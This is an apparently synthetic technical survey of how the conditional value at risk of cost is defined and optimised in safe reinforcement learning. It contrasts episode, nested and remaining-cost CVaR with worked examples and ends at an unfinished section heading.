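# Static episode CVaR and per-step CVaR surrogates in deep safe reinforcement learning

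## What the CVaR of cost can mean over an episode

Safe reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, or agent, by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. The agent learns to collect more reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also receives a cost signal that counts undesirable events, such as a simulated robot driving into a hazard. Most methods limit the average cost of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. This average can be low even if a few episodes are disastrous, so some methods instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. CVaR became popular in finance, where it is often applied to a single loss at the end of a period. An episode's cost may build up over a thousand steps, and CVaR can be applied to it in several ways. These can give different values for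 the same policy, and some papers state one but compute another.

### Constrained decision processes and how agents learn in them

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a non-negative cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The episode cost C is the plain sum of the costs over one complete episode:

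C = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

The budget d is the constraint's limit on cost. In a standard constrained problem, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected episode cost is at most d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use d = 25 for simulated robots that run for up to 1,000 steps, where each violation, such as exceeding a speed threshold, typically adds one unit of cost. To show how an average can hide high-cost episodes, they describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is below the budget, but its cost in those ten episodes is four times the budget.

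Several components recur in the algorithms. A policy gradient estimates, from sampled experience, how a small change to each policy parameter would change the objective, and the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. A critic is a second network that predicts the future reward or cost from a given state and action, so that the policy can learn without waiting for whole episodes to finish. The critic learns by backup, meaning that its target for the current state is the cost of the current step plus its own prediction at the next state. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises while the estimated cost is over budget and falls while it is under. A replay buffer stores past transitions for reuse, so a batch drawn from it mixes early and late states, as well as behaviour from the current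 policy and older ones.

Most critics also discount, multiplying a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, give the common reason, which is that discounting conveniently lets one value function serve every time step of a long task. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, and a policy that spends 25 units evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5. But a collision late in a deployed episode does just as much damage as an early one, so the episode cost C and the definitions below are undiscounted.

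### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let α be the tail mass, the fraction of outcomes that counts as the worst. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α. For a test run of 100 episodes and α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming sort the episode costs and average the ten largest.

VaR and CVaR can be far apart. Only 10% of the illustrative policy's episodes incur any cost, so its VaR at α = 0.1 is zero, while its CVaR is 100. A percentile guarantee, which engineers often call a chance constraint, limits the probability that the episode cost exceeds d to at most α. This policy satisfies that guarantee at d = 25, and would still satisfy it if each of those episodes cost a million. Because CVaR is never below VaR, CVaR(C) ≤ d implies the percentile guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't limit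 how bad the tail is.

Averaging the worst tenth seems to require knowing first where the worst tenth begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that finds VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. In the tail-mass convention it rests on this formula:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α }

Here ν is a trial threshold and (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it does not. Raising ν by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(C > ν)/α times that amount from the second. This lowers the expression as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes lies above ν. The expression reaches its minimum at the VaR, and its value there is the CVaR. The formula is useful for learning because it turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation with one extra variable, and sampled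 episodes can estimate expectations and their gradients. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) built policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms on it in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. The algorithms constrain the CVaR of the whole cumulative cost from the start state and learn ν as an additional parameter.

Papers differ on what α means. Chow and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their version of the formula divides by 1 − α, and their α = 0.95 is a tail mass of 0.05. However, the sentence after their formula describes CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, which fits the other convention, where α is the tail mass. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, writes "confidence level α" but means the tail mass. The safest way to tell which convention a paper uses is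 to look at what its formula divides by. From here on, α always means the tail mass, whatever the original paper wrote.

### Three quantities and one example

The most direct way to apply CVaR to an episode is to treat its total cost as a single random number. This is the *episode CVaR*, or static CVaR:

CVaR(C)

The randomness covers everything that can differ between episodes: the start state, the draws of the policy and the behaviour of the environment.

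*Nested CVaR*, also called dynamic or iterated CVaR, works backwards from the end. At every step it applies CVaR to the immediate cost plus the value already computed for the next state:

Nₜ(sₜ) = CVaR( cₜ + Nₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ ), with N = 0 after the last step

The value for the episode is N₀ at the start state. The CVaR at each step is taken over already computed CVaRs, one for each possible next state, whereas the episode CVaR is taken over actual costs.

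*Remaining-cost CVaR* looks forward from a state and action in the middle of an episode, under a fixed policy:

Γ(s,a) = CVaR( cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … + cₙ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

It applies CVaR once, to the full distribution of the cost from step t onward, and excludes earlier costs.

Suppose an episode has two steps, and each step independently incurs a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 0 otherwise. There is one start state and one action, so only one policy is possible. Let α = 0.1.

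The episode cost is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of episodes therefore includes all those that cost 20, with total probability 0.01, and enough of those that cost 10 to make up the remaining 0.09. The episode CVaR is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 11. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the same value, 10 + (0.01 × 10) / 0.1 = 11, at its minimum, where ν equals the VaR of 10. It gives 20 at both ν = 0 and ν = 20.

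Many papers define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR, which gives the wrong value here. That definition averages over every episode that costs 10 or 20, which is 19% of episodes, and gives about 10.5. Averaging only the costs strictly above the VaR gives 20. Both averages are wrong because many episodes cost exactly 10, and the boundary of the worst tenth falls among them. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such cases, which matter in safe reinforcement learning because costs are often whole-number counts.

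The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second step. That step costs 10 with probability 0.1, so its worst tenth consists entirely of 10s and its CVaR is 10. The recursion then treats the second step as though it were certain to cost 10, so the first step's value is the CVaR of 10 + c₀, which is 20. An episode costs 20 only when both steps cost 10, which happens in one episode in a hundred. Rigter gives a similar example with α = 0.5, two fair coin flips in a row and a cost at the end, where the static CVaR is 3 and the dynamic CVaR is 4.

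The remaining-cost CVaR, Γ, is 11 at the first step. It equals the episode CVaR only because the example has one start state and one action. With several of either, the episode CVaR would pool them into one distribution, while Γ would have a separate value for each start state and action. At the second step, Γ is 10 regardless of what happened before. It is the same for an agent that has already incurred a cost of 10 and may end the episode at 20 as for an agent that has incurred none and cannot exceed 10.

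### What a distributional critic computes

Nested and remaining-cost CVaR are easy to confuse, because deep reinforcement learning usually estimates the second with a network that also learns backwards from the end. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost, Z(s,a), where an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, write out the standard backup for rewards. For costs it reads:

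Z(s,a) has the same distribution as c + γ Z(s′,a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. There is no CVaR anywhere in this equation. In the two-step example (with γ = 1) the critic at the second step holds the distribution "10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0". The backup combines that whole distribution with the first step's cost and recovers the probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Only then does the algorithm take a CVaR, once, and the answer is 11. The nested recursion would have reduced the second step to the number 10 before passing it back, and would have answered 20.

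So an ordinary distributional critic can be used to compute a new static CVaR at every state. However accurate it becomes, it does not compute nested CVaR, because that would require applying CVaR inside the backup, in every target.

When the agent also chooses its actions by these fresh CVaRs, the choice of a′ depends on the tail of Z(s′,a′), so risk aversion affects which distribution the critic learns, although the backup still passes full distributions. Lim and Malik prove that this combination can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the dynamic CVaR, even in problems where the optimal policy is a simple function of the current state.

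### Gagne and Dayan's three approaches

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, studied CVaR as a model of how people and animals plan. They work with rewards, so their tail is the lower one. Their *precommitted* CVaR evaluates risk once, from the start, and corresponds to episode CVaR. Their *nested* CVaR is the nested CVaR defined above. Their *fixed* CVaR applies the same α at each state to the distribution of the remaining return. It corresponds to Γ, except that Γ evaluates a given policy, whereas the fixed approach chooses one by taking, at each state, the action with the best CVaR from there.

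In a small decision problem of theirs, the precommitted and fixed approaches choose differently. An agent moves right from its start state, then either receives 2, with probability 0.9, or lands in a second state, B, with probability 0.1. At B it can take a sure 0 or accept a gamble with a 0.9 chance of 1 and a 0.1 chance of −2. Let α = 0.1. From the start, a plan to gamble at B has a CVaR of (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, and a plan to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, so gambling is the better plan. Once the agent is at B, the gamble's CVaR, recomputed at the same α, covers only its worst tenth and equals −2, so the fixed agent drops its original plan and takes the sure 0.

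This is time inconsistency, where the plan that is best at the start of an episode stops being best when the same criterion is applied afresh at a later state. The precommitted agent avoids the reversal by adjusting α as it goes. The agent reaches B with probability 0.1, so B makes up the entire worst tenth as seen from the start. The right tail mass at B is therefore 1, which gives the plain average and favours the gamble at 0.7 to 0.

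Researchers disagree about which approach to call time-consistent. Lim and Malik call the static CVaR objective time-inconsistent because its best policy may depend on how much reward the agent has collected so far. Gagne and Dayan call the precommitted approach consistent, since an agent that keeps evaluating its choices from the start state carries out its original plan. Both descriptions are correct. The agent's choices can conflict with that plan if it recomputes episode CVaR from scratch during the episode, but not if it keeps track of what the original criterion requires.

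Gagne and Dayan also compare the approaches in a gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner, earns 3 for reaching the goal on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom edge. It is twice as likely to slip when moving right as when moving left. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even from squares next to the drop where it would have quit if it had started there. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back once it has slipped to a lower row. The nested agent quits at once. All three nominally have the same aversion to risk. The differences vanish only at the extremes, where all three approaches reduce to the expected value (α = 1) or tend to the worst case (α → 0).

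### What a bound on each quantity promises

A constraint in safe reinforcement learning is meant to guarantee something about the episodes a policy will produce after deployment. A bound of d on episode CVaR, taken over the worst 10% of episodes, means that those episodes will have an average cost of at most d. Anyone with enough test episodes can check this.

With a budget of 15, the policy in the two-step example satisfies a constraint on static CVaR, which is 11, but violates one on nested CVaR, which is 20. Nested CVaR is not reliably conservative either. Lim and Malik show that nested (dynamic) CVaR is too pessimistic about the static CVaR in some problems and too optimistic in others. A bound on nested CVaR limits one-step tail averages compounded over the episode, which do not correspond to any fixed fraction of deployed episodes.

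The remaining-cost bound means that, from a given state, the worst 10% of possible continuations add at most d on average to the cost already incurred. If the budget in the example is lowered to 10, the second step satisfies Γ ≤ d but the first does not. The episode CVaR exceeds the budget by 1, while the percentile guarantee holds by a wide margin because only one episode in a hundred costs more than 10.

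Published algorithms often use several of these quantities together. Tetteh and Fleming describe the risk measures used in training and in evaluation as "related but not interchangeable". A distributional critic estimates discounted future cost from a state and action, a Lagrange multiplier may respond to the costs of recent episodes, and their own evaluation uses undiscounted totals from complete episodes after training. The mismatch can arise within a single paper. For Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), Yang and colleagues state the constraint as CVaR(C) ≤ d but compute Γ(s,a) in the updates. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the multiplier instead follows the empirical CVaR of realised episode costs, so an error in the critic's estimate of the tail does not directly affect the strength of the penalty. The policy still learns from a distributional cost critic, so one training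 run uses an episode CVaR in the multiplier and a remaining-cost CVaR in the critic.

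## The case for bounding the CVaR of the whole episode's cost

People who set a safety limit usually care about what happens over whole episodes, which episode CVaR measures. They can check a bound on it with only a list of episode costs, without the critic, the discount factor or the policy network. That list is not enough to compute nested CVaR, which depends on what could have happened at each step, or remaining-cost CVaR, which requires many continuations from the same state and action.

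The check does need enough episodes. The earlier policy, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest, has a true CVaR of 100. A test of 100 episodes may contain only seven costly ones, which gives an estimate of 70, while a test with thirteen still gives 100. Small tests therefore tend to underestimate the CVaR. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate usually lies between 90 and 100.

Episode CVaR also depends only on the distribution of total cost. Suppose all the cost in the two-step example came at the second step, with each total as likely as before. Nested CVaR would fall from 20 to 11, while episode CVaR would stay at 11. A designer can therefore change a simulator's time step, or when the agent learns of a cost, without changing what the bound means.

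### Why the best policy may need memory

How much risk is acceptable depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with an accumulated cost of 20 in half of all episodes and 0 in the other half. A shortcut earns one extra unit of reward but adds a cost of 20 with probability 0.1, while the long way round adds no cost. Let the CVaR budget be d = 25 and the tail fraction be α = 0.1. If the robot always takes the shortcut, 5% of episodes have a total cost of 40 and 50% have a total cost of 20, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.1 = 30, which is over budget.

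A policy that observes only the junction can take the shortcut in at most half of the episodes. A policy that also observes the cost so far can take the shortcut every time it has incurred no cost, because the total then cannot exceed 20, and half the time when it has already incurred 20. Both policies have a CVaR of exactly 25, but the second takes the shortcut in 75% of episodes. Under a constraint on average cost, remembering the cost so far would give no such advantage, because a further cost of 20 raises the average by the same amount whatever came before it.

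A method that searches only among memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, may miss the best policy. Some problems do have an optimal policy that is memoryless, and Lim and Malik's algorithm is for those problems.

### Bäuerle and Ott's construction

Control theorists deal with this kind of dependence by state augmentation, which adds to the state whatever summary of the past the decision requires. A survey, *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), dates the technique at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility. For CVaR, the standard construction comes from Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (average value at risk is another name for CVaR). They start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Finding the policy π with the lowest CVaR means minimising over both the policy and the threshold ν, and the order of two minimisations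 doesn't matter:

min over π of CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · min over π of E[(C − ν)⁺] }

The construction first fixes ν and looks for the policy that minimises the expected excess E[(C − ν)⁺]. This is not yet an ordinary decision problem, because the excess depends on the whole sum of costs. To make it one, Bäuerle and Ott add a number x to the state. It starts at ν and falls by the cost of each step, so it always equals the part of the threshold that is left:

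x₀ = ν, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − cₜ

(With discounting, the right-hand side is also divided by γ.) The cost to minimise is now zero until the end of the episode, when it equals the amount by which x has fallen below zero, which is (C − ν)⁺. The agent minimises the ordinary expectation of this cost over states of the form (s, x), and dynamic programming can solve this problem backwards from the last step. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy with access to the full history does better, so the agent has to remember only x.

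The last step is to vary ν, solving again for each value, to minimize the total in braces. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a best ν exists when costs are bounded and some mild technical conditions hold. Finding it may require searching the whole range, because the best policy changes with ν. Each fixed policy gives a convex curve in ν, but the pointwise minimum of several convex curves can have several local minima.

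In the two-step example with ν = 10, x ends at 10 if neither step incurs a cost, at 0 if one does and at −10 if both do. Only the last case incurs a penalty, which is 10, the amount by which the episode cost exceeds ν.

Once ν is fixed, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan halfway, because the rest of the plan is still optimal for the state it has reached and the threshold it has left. Bäuerle and Ott offer this as a time-consistent interpretation of the criterion. The remaining threshold corresponds to the adjusted α in Gagne and Dayan's precommitted approach, but it is an amount of cost rather than a tail probability.

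### Learning from sampled episodes

Dynamic programming requires a known model and a manageable number of states. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient that needs only sampled episodes. They work with rewards. For costs, their formula becomes:

∇CVaR(C) = E[ (C − ν) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) | C ≥ ν ], where ν is the VaR

The sum over t is the change in the policy parameters that would make the episode's actions more likely. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm runs N episodes and takes the αN-th highest cost as its estimate of ν. It then discards every episode with a lower cost, weights each remaining episode by how far its cost exceeds ν, and changes the parameters to make the actions in those episodes less likely.

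An ordinary policy gradient allows the algorithm to subtract any constant from the episode's total. For the CVaR gradient, that constant has to be the VaR, because a change in the policy also changes which episodes belong to the worst tenth. Tamar and colleagues show that if the algorithm applies the ordinary gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting the VaR, the estimate does not approach the true gradient however many episodes it uses, and its error can be arbitrarily large. Their own estimate is also biased, because it relies on an estimated VaR, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes. They prove that gradient steps of this kind converge to a local optimum.

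The proof assumes that the total varies continuously, but many safety benchmarks use whole-number costs. The method also finds only the best policy that the network's inputs allow, so a network that isn't given the cost so far can't learn the better of the two junction policies. Tamar and colleagues maximise CVaR but say that extending the method to a CVaR constraint is straightforward with standard penalty methods.

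Chow and colleagues address the constrained problem directly with an actor-critic that uses the augmented state. The number x again starts at ν. When the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ(−x)⁺/α, which is the excess over ν multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier λ and divided by the tail mass α. Training adjusts the policy, ν and λ together. The policy moves towards more reward and less penalty, ν rises while the cost exceeds it in more than a fraction α of episodes, and λ rises while ν plus the average excess divided by α is above d.

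In the junction example with ν = 20, a robot that has incurred no cost can take the shortcut without risking a penalty. For a robot that has already incurred a cost of 20, the shortcut has an expected excess of 2, so its expected penalty is 20λ, against one unit of reward. At λ = 0.05 the expected penalty equals the reward, so the robot can randomise as the best policy requires. A deterministic rule would give a CVaR of either 20 or 30.

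Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, so a run can settle on a policy worse than the best one. The proof concerns classical policy gradient and actor-critic updates. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL* that Chow and colleagues did not extend their method to the algorithms now common in deep reinforcement learning, such as proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic. The Sauté RL method also puts a remaining amount in the state, but that amount starts at the budget d, and the aim is to keep every episode within budget.

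Sootla and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in an appendix. Bäuerle and Ott showed what information about the past the best policy needs when the only aim is to minimise CVaR. As Sootla and colleagues understand it, nobody had shown the same for maximising reward under a CVaR constraint, so "perhaps some gaps remain" in the justification for Chow and colleagues' approach. The doubt seems less serious when there are finitely many states and possible costs. With ν fixed, the constraint then limits the expected value of a terminal cost, and standard theory shows that some optimal policy depends only on the augmented state and the time step, provided that policies may randomise. The theory does not guarantee that an algorithm adjusting the policy, ν and λ together will find the best combination.

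### Few tail episodes, late signals and a larger state

Estimating a tail takes many samples. With α = 0.1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a batch of 100 episodes takes 100,000 steps to collect, but only ten episodes enter Tamar and colleagues' estimate, and the one with the lowest cost has a weight of zero. Tied costs can leave even fewer episodes with any weight. If a policy has the cost distribution of the two-step example, the estimated VaR is nearly always 10, and only episodes that cost 20 have any weight. More than a third of batches contain no such episode, and the estimated gradient is then almost always zero. Tamar and colleagues recommend importance sampling, which generates more high-cost episodes and reweights them to correct for the oversampling. They report that it helped considerably in their Tetris experiments.

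The augmented problem also gives the agent its feedback late. A collision at step 50 doesn't affect the agent's penalty until the episode ends, and the critic has to propagate that information back through every step in between. The third difficulty is that adding x enlarges the state space, so even a problem with a handful of states becomes continuous when x can take any value. Recent theory has not removed the extra variable. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks accumulated cost, over a range that grows with every stage. A neural network needs only one more input for x, but a tabular method needs a copy of its value table for each level of x.

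Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, argue that the late signal comes from how Bäuerle and Ott set up the value function, not from static CVaR itself. A Bellman operator is the critic's backup applied to all states at once. In the infinite-horizon version of the older construction, there is no cost at any step, so the backup only multiplies the next value by γ. Starting from any bounded function, repeated backups shrink the values to zero, and a critic that has converged to zero contains no information. The correct value function avoids this collapse only because it is unbounded.

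Their remedy is to subtract the amount by which x is already below zero. In terms of costs, each step then carries the penalty

(cₜ − xₜ)⁺ − (−xₜ)⁺

which is the part of the step's cost that falls beyond the remaining threshold. In an undiscounted episode with ν ≥ 0, these penalties add up to (C − ν)⁺, so the objective is the same as before. Muni and colleagues prove that each application of the new operator reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Value iteration therefore converges from any bounded starting point, and the best CVaR follows exactly from the result. The signal is earlier but not always early. If ν = 25 and each violation costs one unit, the first 25 violations still carry no penalty, and each later one carries a penalty of 1.

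Muni and colleagues also give a Q-learning algorithm, which learns from experience without a model. It rounds x to a grid and, because the next x can be calculated from any current x, uses each observed transition to update every level of the grid. This makes up for some of the extra work that the larger state requires, and a single run covers every risk level. They prove that the algorithm converges with probability one to the solution of the rounded problem if the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Rounding can change the CVaR by at most the grid spacing times γ/((1 − γ)α), and this factor is 990 at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1.

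That bound covers the worst case, and a grid of 5,000 levels was enough in Muni and colleagues' experiments. A simulated robot crossed a small map with craters, incurring a cost of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. At small α the learned policies took a longer route with fewer crater entries and had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. The Q-learning results closely matched those of value iteration, except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changed. All of these tests used tables of values, which Muni and colleagues list as a limitation. They also optimise CVaR without a separate reward to trade against it, so the operator has not yet been tested in deep safe reinforcement learning.

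### Why carrying a risk level fails

A rival approach adds a tail mass to the state instead of an amount of cost. This is attractive because a tail mass always lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated cost may have no convenient limit. The approach relies on a correct theorem about fixed policies, by which the CVaR at the start is a weighted average of the CVaRs at the next states. Each next state has its own adjusted tail mass, and an imagined adversary chooses the weights to make the result as bad as possible. In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned this into an algorithm for finding policies that chooses the best action separately for every combination of state and tail mass. Several later methods built on it.

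Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this algorithm can return a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the tail mass. Their counterexample uses rewards and α = 0.5. An episode begins in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The second state always gives 10. With the safe action, the worst half of episodes have a reward of 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, it is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

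The algorithm makes the choices in the wrong order. A real agent commits to a policy first, and that policy determines which episodes fall in the worst half. In the algorithm, the adversary decides how much of the tail to place on the first state before the agent picks its action. If the adversary puts the whole tail there, the agent takes the risky action, whose plain average is 40. The adversary does best by placing 60% of the weight on the first state. Either action then gives 4, but no actual policy has a CVaR of 4. Hau and colleagues note that Bäuerle and Ott's approach doesn't have this flaw. It exchanges two minimisations, which is always valid, while the flawed algorithm exchanges a maximum with a minimum.

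In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the failure to how policies that depend on the carried tail mass are evaluated. They prove that the calculated value of such a policy is never worse than its true CVaR and may be better, so a policy could seem to meet a safety limit that it breaks. The two values agree only if one consistent set of tail masses can account for both the worst episodes and the actions taken in them.

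They also show that one policy cannot be optimal for all risk levels. In a version of the counterexample with a third action, starting tail masses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a tail mass of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

### A deep method for static risk measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025) show in *Beyond CVaR* that a deep distributional critic can work with an augmented state, which adds the reward collected so far and the current discount factor to the usual state. Their method optimises static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail masses and include ordinary CVaR as a special case. It estimates the distribution of the whole episode's return from the start state, uses that distribution to score possible totals, and trains the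 agent to choose actions by the expected score of the final total. It then updates the scoring from the new distribution and repeats. Moghimi and Ku use the changing tail mass only to explain what a finished policy does, which avoids the error that Hau and colleagues found. They prove that the objective never gets worse between rounds if each round finds its best policy, but they don't prove that it reaches the optimum.

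In a simulated trading task, where higher values are better, the static method trained at α = 0.5 reached a CVaR of 0.27 at that tail mass, against 0.14 for a method that reapplied the same CVaR at every state. At α = 0.2 the order reversed, with −0.21 for the static method and −0.17 for the per-state one. The results for Lunar Lander, a harder task of landing a craft in wind, are too noisy to rank the methods. Moghimi and Ku's method scored −13.5 on the CVaR of the worst fifth of episodes when trained for that measure and −8.1 when trained for the plain average, with standard deviations across training runs of 14.5 and 17.4.

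One reason may be that training on CVaR alone ignores everything outside the tail. Bäuerle and Ott give a small example in which a policy is optimal despite incurring a needless cost, because it does so only in episodes outside the worst half. Moghimi and Ku got their best Lunar Lander result on the worst fifth of episodes, −2.9, when they weighted the average and the CVaR equally, though the standard deviation was 20.6. This should be less of a problem when CVaR only limits cost, since the reward still depends on every episode. Moghimi and Ku's method has no such constraint and requires discrete actions, so it does not transfer directly to robots with continuous controls. For those robots, deep algorithms such as TRC and CPPO constrain the CVaR of cost.

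## The case for nesting CVaR step by step

A policy that minimises episode CVaR may have to depend on the cost incurred so far. Nested CVaR removes that need by changing the objective. Supporters of nesting like the simpler computation, but they also argue that an agent that decides step by step should assess risk step by step.

### Ruszczyński's recursion

The general theory comes from Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Lim and Malik write out the CVaR case for rewards, in a form that differs slightly from his. For costs it reads:

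D(s,a) = CVaR( c + γ D(s′,a′) )

The CVaR covers everything that can vary between one action and the next: the cost c, the next state s′ and, if the policy randomises, the next action a′. For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, D is the nested CVaR defined earlier, with discounting added. The best achievable value replaces the policy's next action with the one that has the lowest value:

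D*(s,a) = CVaR( c + γ · min over a′ of D*(s′,a′) )

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses each value through the values one step later. Two properties of CVaR make the equation solvable. *Monotonicity* means that CVaR cannot fall when the cost rises in every outcome. *Translation invariance* means that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to CVaR. Suppose two guesses at D* differ by at most 5 at every state and action. After one backup they differ by at most 5γ, because neither picking the lowest value nor averaging the tail can widen the gap. The backup is therefore a contraction, and repeating it from any bounded guess converges to the same solution. Muni and colleagues proved a similar result for episode CVaR, but only after adding the remaining threshold to the state.

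The same properties explain why the best policy needs no memory. The cost so far adds the same amount to every continuation from s, so it cannot change which action has the lowest value there. By monotonicity, a lower value at s can never raise the value at an earlier state, so the best choice at s is also best for the whole episode. Episode CVaR does not guarantee this. In Gagne and Dayan's small problem, the sure 0 has the better CVaR at state B, but planning to take it makes the CVaR from the start worse.

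The contraction argument requires γ < 1, but the episode cost is undiscounted. If the number of steps is fixed, the recursion can run backwards from the last one. If an episode can go on indefinitely, the nested value may be infinite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the episode continues with probability 0.1. The average cost is about 1.1 and the episode CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 2.1. But the worst tenth of outcomes at each step are those in which the episode continues, so the nested recursion keeps adding 1 and its value is infinite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński, in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, derive conditions under which the undiscounted value stays finite.

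### Choices that do not conflict

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for nesting in terms of rational behaviour. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover the robot's possible costs, and they treat the size of that deposit as the robot's risk. They want this risk to be time-consistent, meaning that if two plans cost the same up to some step, and the first is no riskier than the second in every state the robot could then be in, the first should also be no riskier at the start.

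Episode CVaR can violate this. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with α = 2/3, which also works with simple non-negative costs. A robot reaches one of two states with equal probability. In the first state its cost is 20, 0 or 0, each with probability 1/3, and in the second it is 12, 8 or 8. From either state, the worst two-thirds of outcomes average 10. From the start, all six outcomes are equally likely, and the worst four (20, 12, 8 and 8) average 12. With a limit of 10, the agency would refuse to certify the robot at the start but would accept it one step later in either state. A second plan with a certain cost of 11 would look worse than this one in both states but better from the start.

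Nested CVaR also gives 10 at the start, so the assessments agree. But the worst two-thirds of episodes actually average 12, which is above the nested value. An owner who cares about completed episodes has no obvious reason to prefer the consistent value.

Majumdar and Pavone also ask that a decision not depend on scenarios the robot knows can no longer occur. The precommitted agent in Gagne and Dayan's problem breaks this rule. It gambles at B because it had only a 10% chance of getting there, and it would refuse the same gamble if it were certain to reach B. A nested agent plans from the start to take the sure 0 and still takes it at B. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) makes a similar claim for a wider class of nested measures, that under its conditions the policy dynamic programming finds stays optimal as time passes.

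Majumdar and Pavone add that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this compounded form. Anyone who requires time consistency therefore has to nest some one-step measure, though it need not be CVaR.

### An adversary at every transition

CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure, meaning that it is monotone and translation invariant, scales in proportion to the cost and never penalises diversification. Any coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes within fixed limits. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) gives the limits for CVaR, which let the adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by any factor from 0 to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still add up to one. The adversary maximises the expected cost by starting with the worst outcomes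 and multiplying their probabilities by 1/α until the total reaches one.

Under episode CVaR at α = 0.1, the adversary can make any complete episode at most ten times as likely. Under nested CVaR, it can make each transition up to ten times as likely, and these factors multiply. Over ten steps, a particular sequence of events can become up to ten billion times as likely.

Under this reading, a nested bound can protect against simulator error. Suppose a designer trains a robot in a simulator, and no transition is more than ten times as likely in the real world as in the simulator. If the undiscounted nested CVaR in the simulator is at most 25, the robot's average episode cost in the real world is also at most 25, even if the simulator is wrong at every step. An episode CVaR computed in the simulator doesn't give this protection against errors that compound. The nested bound covers only the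 real-world average, not the real-world tail, and it doesn't protect against events that have zero probability in the simulator.

### How the value grows with the horizon

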